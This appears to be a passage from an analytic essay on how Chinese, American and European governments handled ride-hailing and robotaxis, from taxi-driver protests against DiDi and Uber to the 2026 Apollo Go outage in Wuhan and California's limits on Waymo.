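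Investors paid for much of the growth. Uber received nearly $2 billion from Chinese backers in January 2016, and DiDi raised $7.3 billion that June (Spring, 2016, *China green lights ride-hailing services with new regulations*). The companies spent heavily on discounts for passengers and bonuses for drivers. Wang Fei, a migrant worker who drove for DiDi, said there was "no point" in the work without the bonuses (WGBH, 2017).

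Taxi drivers lost income as a result. By mid-May 2015 they had held more than 70 protests that year, at least a third of them directly about unlicensed cars, according to *China’s taxi drivers force local governments to take action against ride hailing* (2015) by China Labour Bulletin, a labor rights group then based in Hong Kong. The group also reported that officials in Luoyang shut the local offices of DiDi and its merger partner Kuaidi on May 11 after a month of protests, days after officials raided Uber's offices in Guangzhou and Chengdu. Guangzhou was about to launch its own taxi app, so the protests may not have been the only reason for the raid there.

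The protests continued after the ministry proposed national rules in October 2015. Three days later, as many as 100 taxi drivers ambushed DiDi drivers in Heyuan, Guangdong, and beat one who had fled into a drugstore. The police detained 11 taxi drivers, then announced that app-based taxis were still illegal in the city.

Strikes and protests broke out in at least 13 cities in the first two weeks of January 2016. China Labour Bulletin's *Thousands of taxi drivers in several major cities strike over fees, unfair* (2016) reports that the largest, in Nanjing, involved about 13,000 drivers. In Shenzhen, hundreds of drivers ended a two-day strike when the city agreed to pay them 1,000 yuan a month to make up for the competition. The city also promised 2,000 yuan to those who returned to work at once.

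Some of this resistance was to the taxi companies rather than to technology. Most drivers paid a company a high monthly fee for their cars, and the Nanjing strikers wanted those fees cut. China Labour Bulletin thinks the apps only worsened a long-standing conflict between drivers and cab companies. Cities could therefore calm the drivers by making the companies charge less or by restricting the apps, which cost the companies nothing.

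### Why cities sided with the taxis

City governments issued taxi licenses and often owned the largest taxi companies. In Shanghai, the state owned the four largest, which together held more than 70 percent of the market. Licenses were also valuable. In Qingdao, the price of a license fell from 600,000 yuan in 2013 to 300,000 in mid-2015. Taxi companies were therefore the kind of incumbents that Comin and Hobijn's model describes.

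Officials also feared unrest. The most detailed evidence comes from *From Taxi to Didi* (Xiong and Qiao 2025), which draws on 339 interviews conducted over four years in 21 cities with taxi and ride-hailing drivers, company managers, and local and central regulators. Xiong and Qiao found that local officials worried about losing their jobs after a large protest. When the central planning agency urged Shenzhen to be more open to the apps, one local official replied that "taxi drivers will make trouble" if the city relaxed its rules, and that the city would take the blame.

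Taxi drivers are unusually hard to repress. They could strike by not driving and demonstrate by driving to the same place, so police had little legal ground to punish them. Drivers from the same county often lived together and could summon one another within minutes. They also timed their protests deliberately. In Qingdao, they struck around the time the city was to host an international summit in 2018, and more than 100 drivers set off for Beijing to petition the central government. Qingdao officials negotiated and then severely limited ride-hailing. The next year, the city ran a 100-day campaign of random inspections of ride-hailing cars.

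In Beijing and Shanghai, many taxi drivers also had local household registration. The cities had used taxi companies to employ people laid off by state factories in the 1990s and farmers who had lost their land. Most DiDi drivers were migrants. Hao Chen argues that officials answer to registered residents and can ignore migrants. This fits the case well, although here it explains why officials held a new technology back. In Shenzhen, where many taxi drivers were migrants, the drivers got results by striking.

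### How the platforms won the 2016 rules

At first the central government also favored the taxis. In June 2015 the Ministry of Transport invited only transport officials and taxi company managers to a meeting on ride-hailing. The draft rules it published that October would have turned the apps into another kind of taxi company. The final version, which the ministry and six other agencies issued in July 2016, was much more favorable to the apps.

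| Subject | Draft, October 2015 | Final rules, July 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Fares | Set by the government | Set by the market, unless a city decides to control them |
| Private cars | Banned unless registered as taxis | Allowed under a new "ride-hailing" category |
| Number of cars | Cities could set a limit | No limit mentioned |
| Drivers' contracts | Formal employment contract required | Other agreements allowed, so people could drive part time |

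The rules took effect on November 1, 2016. DiDi called them the first by any government to legalize online car-booking nationwide, according to AFP's *China legalises ridesharing services* (2016).

Wen wanted to know why the rules had changed so much, since Chinese drafts usually differ little from the final text. Demand for rides could not have changed enough in a few months to explain the changes. Wen interviewed 41 people, collected more than 300 news articles, and divided the story into two periods. Until October 2015, the companies confronted the transport authorities. Afterward, they used one part of the state against another, like the villagers in O'Brien and Li's *Rightful Resistance in Rural China*.

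The companies looked for allies outside the Ministry of Transport. The planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), wanted economic growth, and the industry ministry oversaw internet companies. The labor ministry wanted jobs for workers laid off from coal mines and steel mills, and DiDi offered to retrain them as drivers. DiDi widely circulated a photograph of its chief executive, Cheng Wei, shaking hands with President Xi Jinping at a conference in December 2015. It also began describing its business in the slogans of Xi and Premier Li Keqiang. An official who attended a meeting on the final rules told Wen that the NDRC had instructed the transport ministry to remove some of the draft's requirements.

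DiDi also stopped trying to drive the taxi companies out of business. In January 2016 it set up scholarships for taxi drivers' children, and by November it had agreements with 150 taxi companies. A manager at one of the platforms told Wen that the industry had learned that the central government's support depended on the taxi trade surviving.

Wen's explanation is plausible but rests on one episode, and 21 of the 41 people interviewed worked for ride-hailing companies. They knew the most about the lobbying but also had reason to think it had worked. Xiong and Qiao give more credit to the public. City residents tired of waiting for taxis disliked the draft, and commentators compared it to Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, which held motor vehicles to walking pace. Five days after the draft came out, economists and legal scholars criticized it at Peking University in front of ministry officials.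 The NDRC also had its own reasons to oppose it. These pressures all came within a few months, so their effects are hard to separate.

By either account, the central government reached a compromise rather than simply deciding that ride-hailing should win. Ministries disagreed, and companies and professors joined the argument. The final text said that ride-hailing should offer "high-quality services and differentiated operations," meaning it should not compete directly with ordinary taxis. It also let cities add requirements for cars and drivers. Xiong and Qiao think the transport ministry left these decisions to the cities partly to avoid blame.

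### The cities' own limits

Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen published draft rules in October 2016, before the national rules took effect. Drivers would need local household registration, and their cars would need local license plates. DiDi said that fewer than 10,000 of its 410,000 drivers in Shanghai were local residents (Chen, 2016, *3 Large Chinese Cities Eye Tougher Requirements for Ride-Hailing Services' Drivers*). Dazhong, a state-owned taxi company in Shanghai, welcomed the proposal.

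Beijing and Shanghai kept most of these requirements in their final rules that December. Du and Xu (2016) quote a Beijing official in *Car-hailing rules aim to improve urban traffic* who said that only 25 percent of public comments had opposed the residency rule. Beijing made small concessions on car size and gave drivers five months to comply. According to China Daily's *Limits on car-hailing not the best way out* (2017), just 10.7 percent of DiDi's drivers in Beijing were permanent residents.

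Other cities followed with their own rules. In Nanjing, officials expected 90 percent of the 350,000 registered ride-hailing cars to leave the business, while the city's taxi companies launched a joint app. Xiong and Qiao collected the regulations of 252 cities and found that all but two, Chengdu and Luzhou, set a minimum standard for cars. About half set it by price, and many required a ride-hailing car to cost at least 1.2 times as much as a taxi. Such rules outlawed the cheapest rides, which taxi drivers feared most.

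Some cities compensated the taxi drivers instead. Taiyuan, in northern China, wanted investment from both DiDi and the carmaker BYD. In 2016 it required all 8,200 of its petrol taxis to be replaced with electric BYD cars, with subsidies covering up to 220,000 yuan of each car's 300,000 yuan price. The deal made the city friendlier to DiDi and gave taxi drivers cars that could compete. Shenzhen, BYD's home city, gave taxi companies extra licenses for switching to electric cars and had them charge drivers less in return. Both cities could afford these deals because the money also supported a local industry.

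Fear of strikes was one reason for the limits, but Beijing and Shanghai were also trying to reduce traffic and hold down their populations, and a residency rule served both aims. Xiong and Qiao argue that such rules also gave officials an easy, visible way to show that they had listened to taxi drivers.

Drivers and platforms ignored many of the limits. "I might just continue doing business illegally," one migrant driver in Beijing told Chen, and DiDi kept paying fines for some of its drivers. But enforcement sometimes hurt drivers. In March 2017, at least 100 DiDi drivers in Nanjing went on strike because the city had raised its fines and the company was refusing to pay them, according to China Labour Bulletin's *Ride-hailing app drivers in Nanjing strike against hefty fines and poor pay* (2017).

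The central government also objected to some local limits. The NDRC investigated Lanzhou, which had capped the number of cars, and the legal office of the national legislature began a review of residency rules. Shanghai nevertheless kept its residency and license plate requirements when it amended its rules in December 2024 (Shanghai Municipal People's Government, *Several Provisions of Shanghai Municipality on the Administration of Online Taxi Booking*, 2025). The city has therefore had a law for at least eight years that would exclude most of the people who first drove for DiDi there.

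### Uber in the United States, Germany, Sweden and France

Democracies differed from one another at least as much as they differed from China. *Regulating Uber* (Thelen 2018) compares the United States, Germany and Sweden. In all three, Uber started with an expensive service that broke few rules and soon added a cheap one with unlicensed drivers, called UberX in America and UberPop in Europe. Taxi companies in America and Germany fought Uber fiercely. To find out what people were arguing about, Thelen used interviews and coded 631 newspaper articles by subject and by the groups they mentioned.

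In the United States, Uber dealt with one city or state at a time. It built a large group of customers and then asked them to lobby. In 2015, when New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed limiting the number of cars, Uber added a tab to its app that let users complain to the city. New York dropped the plan but imposed a cap in 2018. Cities that refused Uber saw neighbors accept it, and politicians of both parties feared looking hostile to technology.

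Some US states overrode their cities. Voters in Austin, Texas, chose in May 2016 to keep fingerprint checks for drivers, and Uber and Lyft left the city. A year later the Texas legislature replaced the city's rules with weaker statewide ones, and both companies returned. Austin's voters had fewer ways to resist their state government than Qingdao's taxi drivers had to resist their own government.

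Germany also had powerful taxi companies, but they were organized nationally and went straight to court. UberPop started in Berlin in April 2014. It launched in Hamburg in July and faced an injunction there within days, and in September a court banned it nationwide. A Frankfurt court confirmed the ban in March 2015. German politicians on the left and right criticized Uber for breaking the law. The taxi industry appeared in 58 percent of the German articles, against 23 percent of the American ones. When Thelen wrote, Uber offered only limited services in Berlin and Munich. It later returned to many German cities by working with licensed hire-car companies.

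Sweden lifted its limits on taxi numbers and fares in 1990, so Uber could operate there with little conflict at first. Conflict later arose over tax, because Uber collected fares through the Netherlands and the Swedish authorities could not see what drivers earned. Unions joined taxi companies and tax officials in arguing that everyone must help pay for the welfare state. Uber ended UberPop in May 2016 but kept its service with licensed drivers. A government commission proposed equipment that would report fares to the tax authorities.

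French taxi drivers behaved more like those in China. A law of October 2014 banned paid rides with unlicensed drivers, but Uber kept running UberPop, which offered such rides, while it challenged the law. On June 25, 2015, taxi drivers blocked roads to the Paris airports, burned tires and overturned cars. That day, the interior minister ordered the police to stop UberPop in the Paris region. Uber suspended it on July 3, and in September the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, upheld the ban. Uber's service with licensed drivers continued.

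| | Cheap rides with private drivers began | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2012–2013 | California legalized them in September 2013, and most other states had followed by 2017 |
| China | 2014–2015 | Legal nationwide from November 2016, with limits set by cities |
| Germany | April 2014 | Courts banned them nationally from September 2014 |
| France | February 2014 | Banned by law in October 2014, suspended in July 2015 |
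| Sweden | 2014 | Ended in May 2016, while licensed drivers continued |

Thelen argues that national institutions determined what the conflict was about in each country, and therefore who joined forces against Uber. The evidence cannot prove this, because a comparison of three countries leaves room for many other explanations and newspaper coverage depends on what editors find interesting. But it does rule out some simple theories, since Germany and the United States both had tightly regulated taxi markets and strong taxi lobbies, yet had opposite results.

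The number of veto points also fails to predict the outcome. Hundreds of American cities and states could have stopped Uber, yet America allowed the cheap service most widely. This was possible because Uber didn't ask for permission. A railway needs land and approval before anyone can ride on it, so an objector only has to delay the approval. An app can start immediately, and by the time its opponents persuade somebody to stop it, many voters may be using it. DiDi had the same advantage in China, so the cities' rules came too late to prevent ride-hailing from becoming common.

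### Who used it sooner

The available figures show no early lead for China over the United States in ride-hailing use. China should have had one if its power to override public resistance had sped adoption. The China Internet Network Information Center, an official body, counted 168 million users of private-car services at the end of 2016, or roughly 15 percent of Chinese adults, and 333 million, or roughly 30 percent, two years later. In Pew Research Center surveys, 15 percent of American adults had used ride-hailing by late 2015 and 36 percent by late 2018.

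The gap between the countries means little because the two sets of surveys asked different questions. Americans are also richer, but they own more cars, so they have less need to hail one. DiDi was available in more than 400 Chinese cities in mid-2016, and Thelen counted 257 American cities with Uber in late 2017, but a Chinese "city" usually includes a whole region.

China's local limits seem to have had little effect. The number of users almost doubled in the two years after Beijing and Shanghai adopted theirs, which would have been unlikely if full enforcement had removed most drivers in those cities. Ride-hailing grew fastest while private-car services were still illegal in most places, so a lack of legal permission was probably never what limited growth. Phones, mobile payment, cheap labor and investors' subsidies mattered more.

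### The order to remove DiDi

DiDi raised $4.4 billion by selling shares on the New York Stock Exchange at the end of June 2021. On July 2, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, announced a security review of DiDi. Two days later it ordered app stores to remove DiDi's app, accusing the company of collecting personal data illegally. Chan (2021), in *Didi warns of ‘adverse impact’ after 25 apps are removed from mobile*, reported that the regulator banned another 25 DiDi apps the following Friday. People who already had the app could keep using it, but DiDi could not register new users.

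DiDi had reportedly ignored official warnings to delay the share sale, according to DigiChina's *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe ‘Despicable’ Data Abuses* (2022), which translated the regulator's decision. The regulator listed 16 violations, including collecting 107 million items of facial recognition data from passengers. It said other findings concerned national security and would remain secret. ABC17 News reported that many observers thought the real offense was listing abroad. Both explanations could be true, since DiDi's data on where people travel would worry a security agency more once foreign investors and American regulators were involved.

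DiDi left the New York exchange in June 2022 and paid a fine of 8.026 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) that the regulator imposed that July. The regulator let it register new users again in January 2023, after an investigation that had lasted 18 months, according to TechNode (2023).

Five years earlier, DiDi had defeated the transport ministry by finding allies elsewhere in the state. Once the security authorities and the top leadership turned against the company, it had no useful ally left. No court suspended the order while it argued its case, and no legislature held a hearing. DiDi said it had stopped taking new users on July 3, a day before the public order.

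In London, by contrast, the transport authority refused to renew Uber's license in 2017 and again in 2019, citing passenger safety. Uber appealed both times and kept operating during the appeals, and in September 2020 a judge gave it a new license. Here veto points protected the company with the new technology. They don't always do so: German courts stopped UberPop within months, though the companies that sued had to prove in public that Uber was breaking an existing law.

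The order against DiDi didn't stop ride-hailing. Rivals such as Meituan advertised for DiDi's drivers and passengers, and the official count of ride-hailing users in China rose from 365 million at the end of 2020 to 453 million a year later. But in the summer of 2021 the government used the same power against an entire technology when it closed the country's bitcoin mines, the warehouses of computers that process transactions in the currency. Cambridge University researchers estimated that China's share of the world's bitcoin computing power fell from more than 40 percent in the spring to almost none in July, then recovered to about a fifth by September as mines ran covertly.

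Investors in new technology in China have to consider this risk along with the state's help. Horn thought that British manufacturers bought machines because they trusted the government to protect them from rioters. DiDi's investors had less to fear from taxi drivers than from the government, whose actions cut the company's value by tens of billions of dollars.

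## Robotaxis in Wuhan

Robotaxis, or driverless taxis, compete with both taxi drivers and the DiDi drivers whom the taxi drivers once fought. China's largest robotaxi operation is in Wuhan, a city of about 14 million people, where the internet company Baidu runs a service called Apollo Go. According to Bloomberg News, Chinese regulators have twice stopped issuing robotaxi permits because of events in Wuhan, first in late 2024, after residents complained about jobs, and again in April 2026, after more than 100 Apollo Go cars stopped in traffic on the same evening.

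### How Chinese permits work

Engineers grade automated driving from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5, where the car can drive anywhere. A Level 3 car drives itself but may ask the person in the driver's seat to take over. A Level 4 car can drive without a human ready to take over, but only within a defined area or set of conditions, such as the mapped streets of one city. Apollo Go's cars are Level 4.

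Central ministries set the general rules, and cities issue most of the permits. In 2021 the ministries of industry, public security and transport published trial standards for testing automated cars on public roads, and cities such as Shenzhen and Xiamen based their own detailed rules on these. Draft rules from Shanghai's industry commission, *上海市智能网联汽车测试与示范实施办法（修订稿）*, divide a company's progress into four stages. In road testing, the company tries out its cars on approved streets. In demonstration use, the cars may carry passengers or goods as a trial. In demonstration operation, the company may run them as a transport business, still as a trial. Commercial operation is the last stage. The industry commission leads this work, the transport commission oversees the taxi service, and the police issue the number plates.

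Moving through these stages can take years. Shanghai issued China's first test plates for self-driving cars in March 2018, for 5.6 kilometers of road. According to the Shanghai government's *Timeline of city's development of robotaxi industry* (2025), the city did not license companies to carry passengers in driverless taxis until July 2024.

The ministries have sometimes been more cautious than the cities. In late 2023 the transport ministry issued trial guidelines under which a "highly automated" taxi, the Chinese term for Level 4, should have a safety employee on board. One person could remotely monitor up to three "fully automated" taxis, according to MLex's *Highly automated taxis should have safety person on board, Chinese regulator says* (2023). Read literally, this would put an employee in every Apollo Go car. CSET's translation, *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services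 for Autonomous Vehicles*, instead interprets the remote-monitoring exception as covering driverless taxis in general. Wuhan had let Baidu run cars without a safety driver since 2022 and continued to do so.

### Why Wuhan opened its roads

Wuhan has built cars for decades, including for Honda, Renault and General Motors, and its leaders decided early to seek a lead in self-driving ones, according to Sixth Tone's *Baidu’s Mass Robotaxi Rollout Stirs Heated Debate in China*. The city set up a national test zone beside its car plants, with roadside equipment that exchanges data with vehicles over a 5G network.

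By the end of 2023 Wuhan had opened nearly 3,400 kilometers of road to automated cars, counting one direction only. The network covered 12 districts and about 3,000 square kilometers, with more than 7.7 million residents. No other Chinese city had opened as much, according to 黄, 刘 and 张 (2024), in *武汉加速跃向全球“自动驾驶”第一城*, an article in the provincial newspaper. They also write that Wuhan was the first Chinese city to publish a policy for commercial trials of cars with nobody inside to take over. In February 2024 the city let those cars cross the Yangtze, which Baidu said doubled the area and population its service could reach.

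Fortune's *China’s gig workers stress over their incomes* (2024), which reprints a Bloomberg report, mentions relaxed local regulators and difficult driving among Baidu's own reasons for choosing Wuhan. Rivers divide the city into three parts, and its drivers have a reputation for ignoring traffic rules, so a car that can drive there should also manage in easier places.

Opening roads to test cars did not take anyone's land, and there is no record of organized opposition before the robotaxis began competing for passengers. Wuhan allowed driverless service about two years before Shanghai, though both cities answer to the same central government and have similar authority over their residents. The power to override resistance therefore does not easily explain the difference. Wuhan's leaders seem to have wanted the industry more, or worried less about accidents.

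### The dispute of July 2024

By mid-2024 Apollo Go was charging 4 to 16 yuan for a 10-kilometer trip that cost 18 to 30 yuan in an ordinary ride-hailing car. Subsidies accounted for much of the difference. Bloomberg's reporters paid about 14 yuan for a ride after a discount of almost 26 yuan. Residents complained that the cars drove slowly and stopped without warning, and nicknamed them "silly radishes," a play on the service's Chinese name.

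A local taxi company, Wuhan Jianshe Automotive Passenger Transportation, signed a statement that called for tighter limits on where the robotaxis could go and claimed that the technology "makes the lower class hungry." Then, on July 7, an Apollo Go car hit a pedestrian. Baidu said the collision was mild and the pedestrian had been jaywalking, but videos of it spread and turned the local complaint into a national argument about jobs.

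City officials responded within days to what they called rumors. They told Chinese media that the taxi trade was "relatively stable" and that Apollo Go had about 400 cars in Wuhan, not the 1,000 claimed online. They did not mention that Baidu planned to have at least 1,000 robotaxis in the city by the end of the year.

The fleet was small compared with the taxi trade, which employed an estimated 24,000 drivers. Local authorities said that a robotaxi completed up to 20 orders a day, while the average ride-hailing driver completed 13.2. At those rates, 400 robotaxis could do the work of at most about 600 drivers, and 1,000 could do the work of at most about 1,500. Wuhan's officials had warned in May that there were already too many ride-hailing drivers, so competition among drivers had probably cut incomes more than the robotaxis had. Robotaxi fares and the planned expansion were a greater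 threat to taxi companies than the cars already on the road.

### The freeze that followed

The state's response to this anger is poorly documented. *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a Bloomberg report in The Star from April 2026, says regulators froze approvals in late 2024 for several months "to calm public sentiment" and resumed issuing permits in early 2025. The report mainly covers a later halt, for which it cites people familiar with the matter. It mentions the 2024 freeze only as background and gives no source for it. It also says that Wuhan residents "protested," but the 2024 reports describe online anger, complaints and the taxi company's statement, with no strikes or marches. Scanlon's similar account of a driverless taxi company held back by drivers' complaints may have the same origin, so it adds little certainty.

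Other records are consistent with a freeze but can't confirm it. Shanghai's timeline lists driverless licenses in July 2024 and nothing more until July 2025. The Beijing government's *Beijing Expands Its Unmanned Driving Fleet! Up to Five Passengers Per Ride* (2025) describes the city's approval in February 2025 of driverless commercial rides by WeRide, another Chinese robotaxi company. But cities issue such permits in irregular batches, and a gap of several months is not unusual.

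Local lawmakers meanwhile kept promoting the technology. On December 30, 2024, the legislature of Hubei province issued a regulation to encourage automated cars in Wuhan, according to Amara's *China's Wuhan city issues regulations to promote intelligent connected vehicle development*. Beijing passed its own regulation the next day. Its text, published in 北京市人大常委会's *北京市人民代表大会常务委员会公告* (2024), requires the city to keep its technology, industry and employment policies consistent. This requirement suggests that officials were thinking about drivers' jobs, but it gives drivers no right to block anything.

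Regulators may also have had safety reasons for the freeze. Several Apollo Go cars stalled in Wuhan in July 2024 and blocked traffic, and a mapping fault interrupted the service in August, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融科技日报 (*用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启*, 2026). The freeze probably happened, but the evidence for its motive is one unsourced sentence and a similar account by Scanlon.

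### The outage of March 31, 2026

On the evening of March 31, 2026, Apollo Go cars stopped all over Wuhan, many of them in moving traffic. Police blamed a "system malfunction" for stopping more than 100 cars and said nobody was hurt, AP reported. Videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars.

Wang (2026) reported for Jiemian News, in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, that one passenger, Lu Guanggu, was stuck on an elevated section of a ring road. A trip that should have taken 20 minutes took almost two hours. Nobody answered Lu's calls to customer service, and after about half an hour a recorded message in the car blamed a network issue. Lu could open the doors but stayed inside because traffic was passing so close.

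A Level 4 car drives itself but stays in contact with a control center, where staff can watch it and help if it gets stuck. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, told Wang that a failure of this link was more likely than a fault in the driving software. Designers program such cars to take a low-risk action when something important fails, and the simplest is to stop. Stopping is reasonable for a single car on a quiet street, but when a whole fleet depends on the same link, a failure can stop every car at once and strand passengers in fast traffic. Zhu said the cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside.

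Robotaxis have had this problem outside China too. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and robotaxis belonging to Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, stopped in the streets.

### The national halt

Reports conflict on whether service resumed the next day. Apollo Go's customer service told Jiemian News that rides in Wuhan had resumed, while 金融科技日报 reports that customer service confirmed a citywide suspension. Either way, the service was then suspended for about four months.

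On April 14, three ministries told cities across the country to inspect their automated-driving programs and supervise emergency responses more closely, Hu reported for the financial news site Bamboo Works. Bloomberg reported on April 29 that regulators had stopped issuing new Level 4 permits, so companies could not add cars, start new tests or enter new cities. Bloomberg cited anonymous sources, and Reuters said it could not immediately verify the report (*China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026).

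Robotaxi fleets nevertheless grew during the halt. Pony.ai, a competitor of Baidu, had more than 1,700 cars by May 24, about 250 more than two months earlier, according to Caixin's *China Robotaxi Firms Expand Fleets Despite Regulatory Pause* (2026). WeRide added about 200 in China between late March and the end of April. Both companies also kept their existing services running. They may have expanded under permits that cities had already issued, or counted cars that were not yet carrying passengers, but the halt did not stop the whole industry as abruptly as Bloomberg's description implies.

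The safety review's known requirements are general. Local governments had to review their own programs and strengthen safety monitoring. In Dongguan, a city next to Shenzhen, Apollo Go reportedly had to carry out safety drills and vehicle inspections before it could gradually restart. Neither the ministries nor Baidu explained publicly what had failed in Wuhan, so outsiders cannot judge whether the drills addressed it.

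Regulators completed the review in late June, and some cities then began issuing permits again, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), another Bloomberg report. One of the first went to Momenta, a Chinese self-driving company, for trials in Shenzhen. Shenzhen had passed a looser version of its own law on May 25, during the halt, and it took effect on July 1. Hu had expected the pause to set the industry back by perhaps a year or more, but permits resumed about three months after Bloomberg first reported the halt.

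Apollo Go has returned to only part of Wuhan. Residents saw its cars on the streets from early July, some with safety drivers. By early August people could order rides in three districts away from the busiest parts of the center. A user in one of them, Caidian, reported waiting a long time without getting a car. 金融科技日报 wrote in September that the company had still not disclosed the cause of the outage or the repairs. The city's transport bureau had promised in April to publish its findings.

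On August 18 the company updated its terms of service to describe the technology as still being tested and to list network failures, hacking and power cuts as known risks that passengers accept by ordering a ride. A week later the national legislature began considering a revised traffic law that would instead make the manufacturer answer for traffic violations a car commits while driving itself, unless the manufacturer could prove that the automated system was not responsible.

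### Apollo Go's rides by quarter

Baidu reports the number of rides in its quarterly results. From the third quarter of 2025 it counted only rides without a safety driver, so comparisons with earlier quarters slightly understate growth.

| Quarter | Rides | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | 826,000 | |
| Q2 2024 | 899,000 | |
| Q3 2024 | 988,000 | Wuhan dispute in July |
| Q4 2024 | 1.1 million | Reported permit freeze |
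| Q1 2025 | More than 1.4 million | Permits reportedly resume |
| Q2 2025 | More than 2.2 million | |
| Q3 2025 | 3.1 million | |
| Q4 2025 | 3.4 million | |
| Q1 2026 | 3.2 million | Wuhan outage on the last evening |

Rides rose by 9 to 11 percent in each of the last three quarters of 2024, despite that year's permit freeze. A freeze would slow growth rather than reduce rides directly, since the cars already on the road could keep working. Rides increased 27 percent in the first quarter of 2025, when permits reportedly resumed, and 57 percent in the second, so the freeze may have been holding the service back. But Baidu was also introducing a new car that cost 200,000 yuan, 60 percent less than its previous model, and cheaper cars would have sped up growth in any case.

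The fleet also grew more slowly than planned. Baidu wanted at least 1,000 robotaxis in Wuhan by the end of 2024, but in May 2025 it reported just over 1,000 driverless cars across all its cities. This is better evidence of a delay than the ride figures, but it does not show whether permits, money or production caused the shortfall.

The outage did not cause the small fall in the first quarter of 2026, because it came only hours before the quarter ended. Weekly rides peaked above 350,000 in March, compared with an average of about 246,000 for the quarter.

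Reports on Baidu's results for the next two quarters give distance instead of rides. Apollo Go's cars drove about 34 million kilometers in the third quarter of 2026, and their total passed 390 million by October 31, according to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026). The total a year earlier was about 240 million, so the third quarter was slightly below the year's average of roughly 37 million a quarter. Apollo Go was therefore no longer growing quickly, after nearly tripling its rides in 2025. Losing Wuhan for a month of that quarter, and then regaining only part of it, probably contributed. Driverless orders in Shenzhen rose about 170 percent from the previous quarter, and the service also expanded in Dubai, so growth elsewhere may hide a larger loss in Wuhan than the totals show. Baidu publishes no separate figures for Wuhan.

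### Stopping for protest and stopping for failure

If Bloomberg's account of 2024 is right, the government, which had ample power to override Wuhan's taxi drivers, chose to slow the rollout when robotaxis were doing the work of perhaps 600 people. This fits the earlier evidence that Chinese officials make concessions before unrest becomes large. The concession was limited, since Apollo Go kept all its cars and the drivers won no lasting restriction on the service.

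The 2026 halt went further, taking hundreds of cars off Wuhan's streets as well as stopping permits, and it began without any protest. The main limit was the technology. Ignoring public opinion would not have made the cars' connections more reliable, and leaving them on the road would have risked a worse accident. The central government's power mattered in a different way, because it could make every city review its program after one company's failure in one place, and then let permits resume without publishing an explanation.

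The motives overlapped to some extent. A collision helped start the 2024 dispute, and Bloomberg reported that in 2026 the central government was also weighing public anger about AI and jobs. If officials used the outage to slow a technology that worried drivers, public resistance also caused part of the later delay. The quick return of permits makes this less likely, because the drivers' situation had not changed by July.

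## Robotaxis in Texas, New York and Dubai

In China, ministries in the capital can make every city review its robotaxis at once. In the United States, the states hold most of that power and disagree about whether a city may refuse driverless cars. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, carries passengers in four Texas cities whose councils have no power to stop it. It carries none in New York, where drivers, unions and legislators helped keep it out. Dubai's residents have almost no formal way to object, but robotaxis arrived years later than the government had planned.

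### Texas and its cities

The Texas legislature passed Senate Bill 2205 in 2017, before any company was ready to run a large robotaxi service there. The law preempts local rules, so cities may not regulate automated vehicles or charge companies a fee for the right to run them. Companies did not need the state's permission either. Their cars only had to be insured and registered, carry a data recorder, meet federal standards and be capable of obeying traffic law.

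Waymo has acknowledged that its cars in Austin repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to load children during the 2025–26 school year. The school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road at the hours when buses run. Waymo declined and updated its software instead. Without the 2017 law, the city council could have tried to order the cars off the road during those hours.

In 2025 the legislature passed Senate Bill 2807, which requires companies that carry passengers or goods in driverless vehicles to get authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles and to give police and fire crews a plan for dealing with the vehicles. The department can restrict or withdraw the authorization if the vehicles endanger the public. Texas therefore has a veto point for robotaxis again, in a state agency whose board the governor appoints.

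The 2017 law did not bring robotaxis to Texas quickly. Cruise, then owned by General Motors, began a small driverless service in Austin at the end of 2022, and Waymo did not open there until March 2025, more than four years after it began carrying the public in Phoenix. The technology held back deployment for most of the period after the law passed, because the legislature had removed a legal obstacle before any company was ready to run a robotaxi service.

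### California's regulators and San Francisco

A robotaxi company in California needs permits from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) judges whether the cars are safe, and the California Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. Cities can comment on the permit applications but cannot block them.

On August 10, 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission voted 3–1 to let Waymo and Cruise charge for rides all over San Francisco at any hour. The city's transport officials had asked for a slower expansion in stages. The fire department had recorded dozens of cases in which driverless cars got in the way of its crews.

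The officials soon proved right about one of the two companies. A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, and the DMV told the company to halve its fleet. On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The software misjudged the collision, and the car then pulled over with the woman still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually the safer choice, and it is what Zhu Xichan, the Shanghai professor, wanted the stalled cars in Wuhan to do. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on October 24 and accused the company of withholding the footage of the dragging. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024.

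Waymo kept its permits and grew. In March 2024 the commission let it charge for rides in Los Angeles, again over the objections of local officials. San Francisco is one of the few cases that meet all three conditions for supporting the claim. It is hard to estimate how much time the state saved by overriding the city, because the city had asked for limits on expansion, not a ban.

The same dispute has since reached San Diego. In August 2026 the commission approved Waymo's expansion to an area covering 18 counties, and the company opened in the city at the start of September. Two weeks later, when residents had already begun using the cars, the city council voted unanimously to ask the state to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars may operate, according to *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (Voice of San Diego, 2026). Local transport officials repeated the request in November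 after an incident at a trolley station, according to *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026).

California's cities cannot stop Waymo, but the state DMV can. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo appeared to try to get around highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. On November 11, the DMV barred the company from the state's freeways. A DMV spokesman cited "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones," according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*. The department had imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May, and Waymo had gradually resumed freeway rides from late July.

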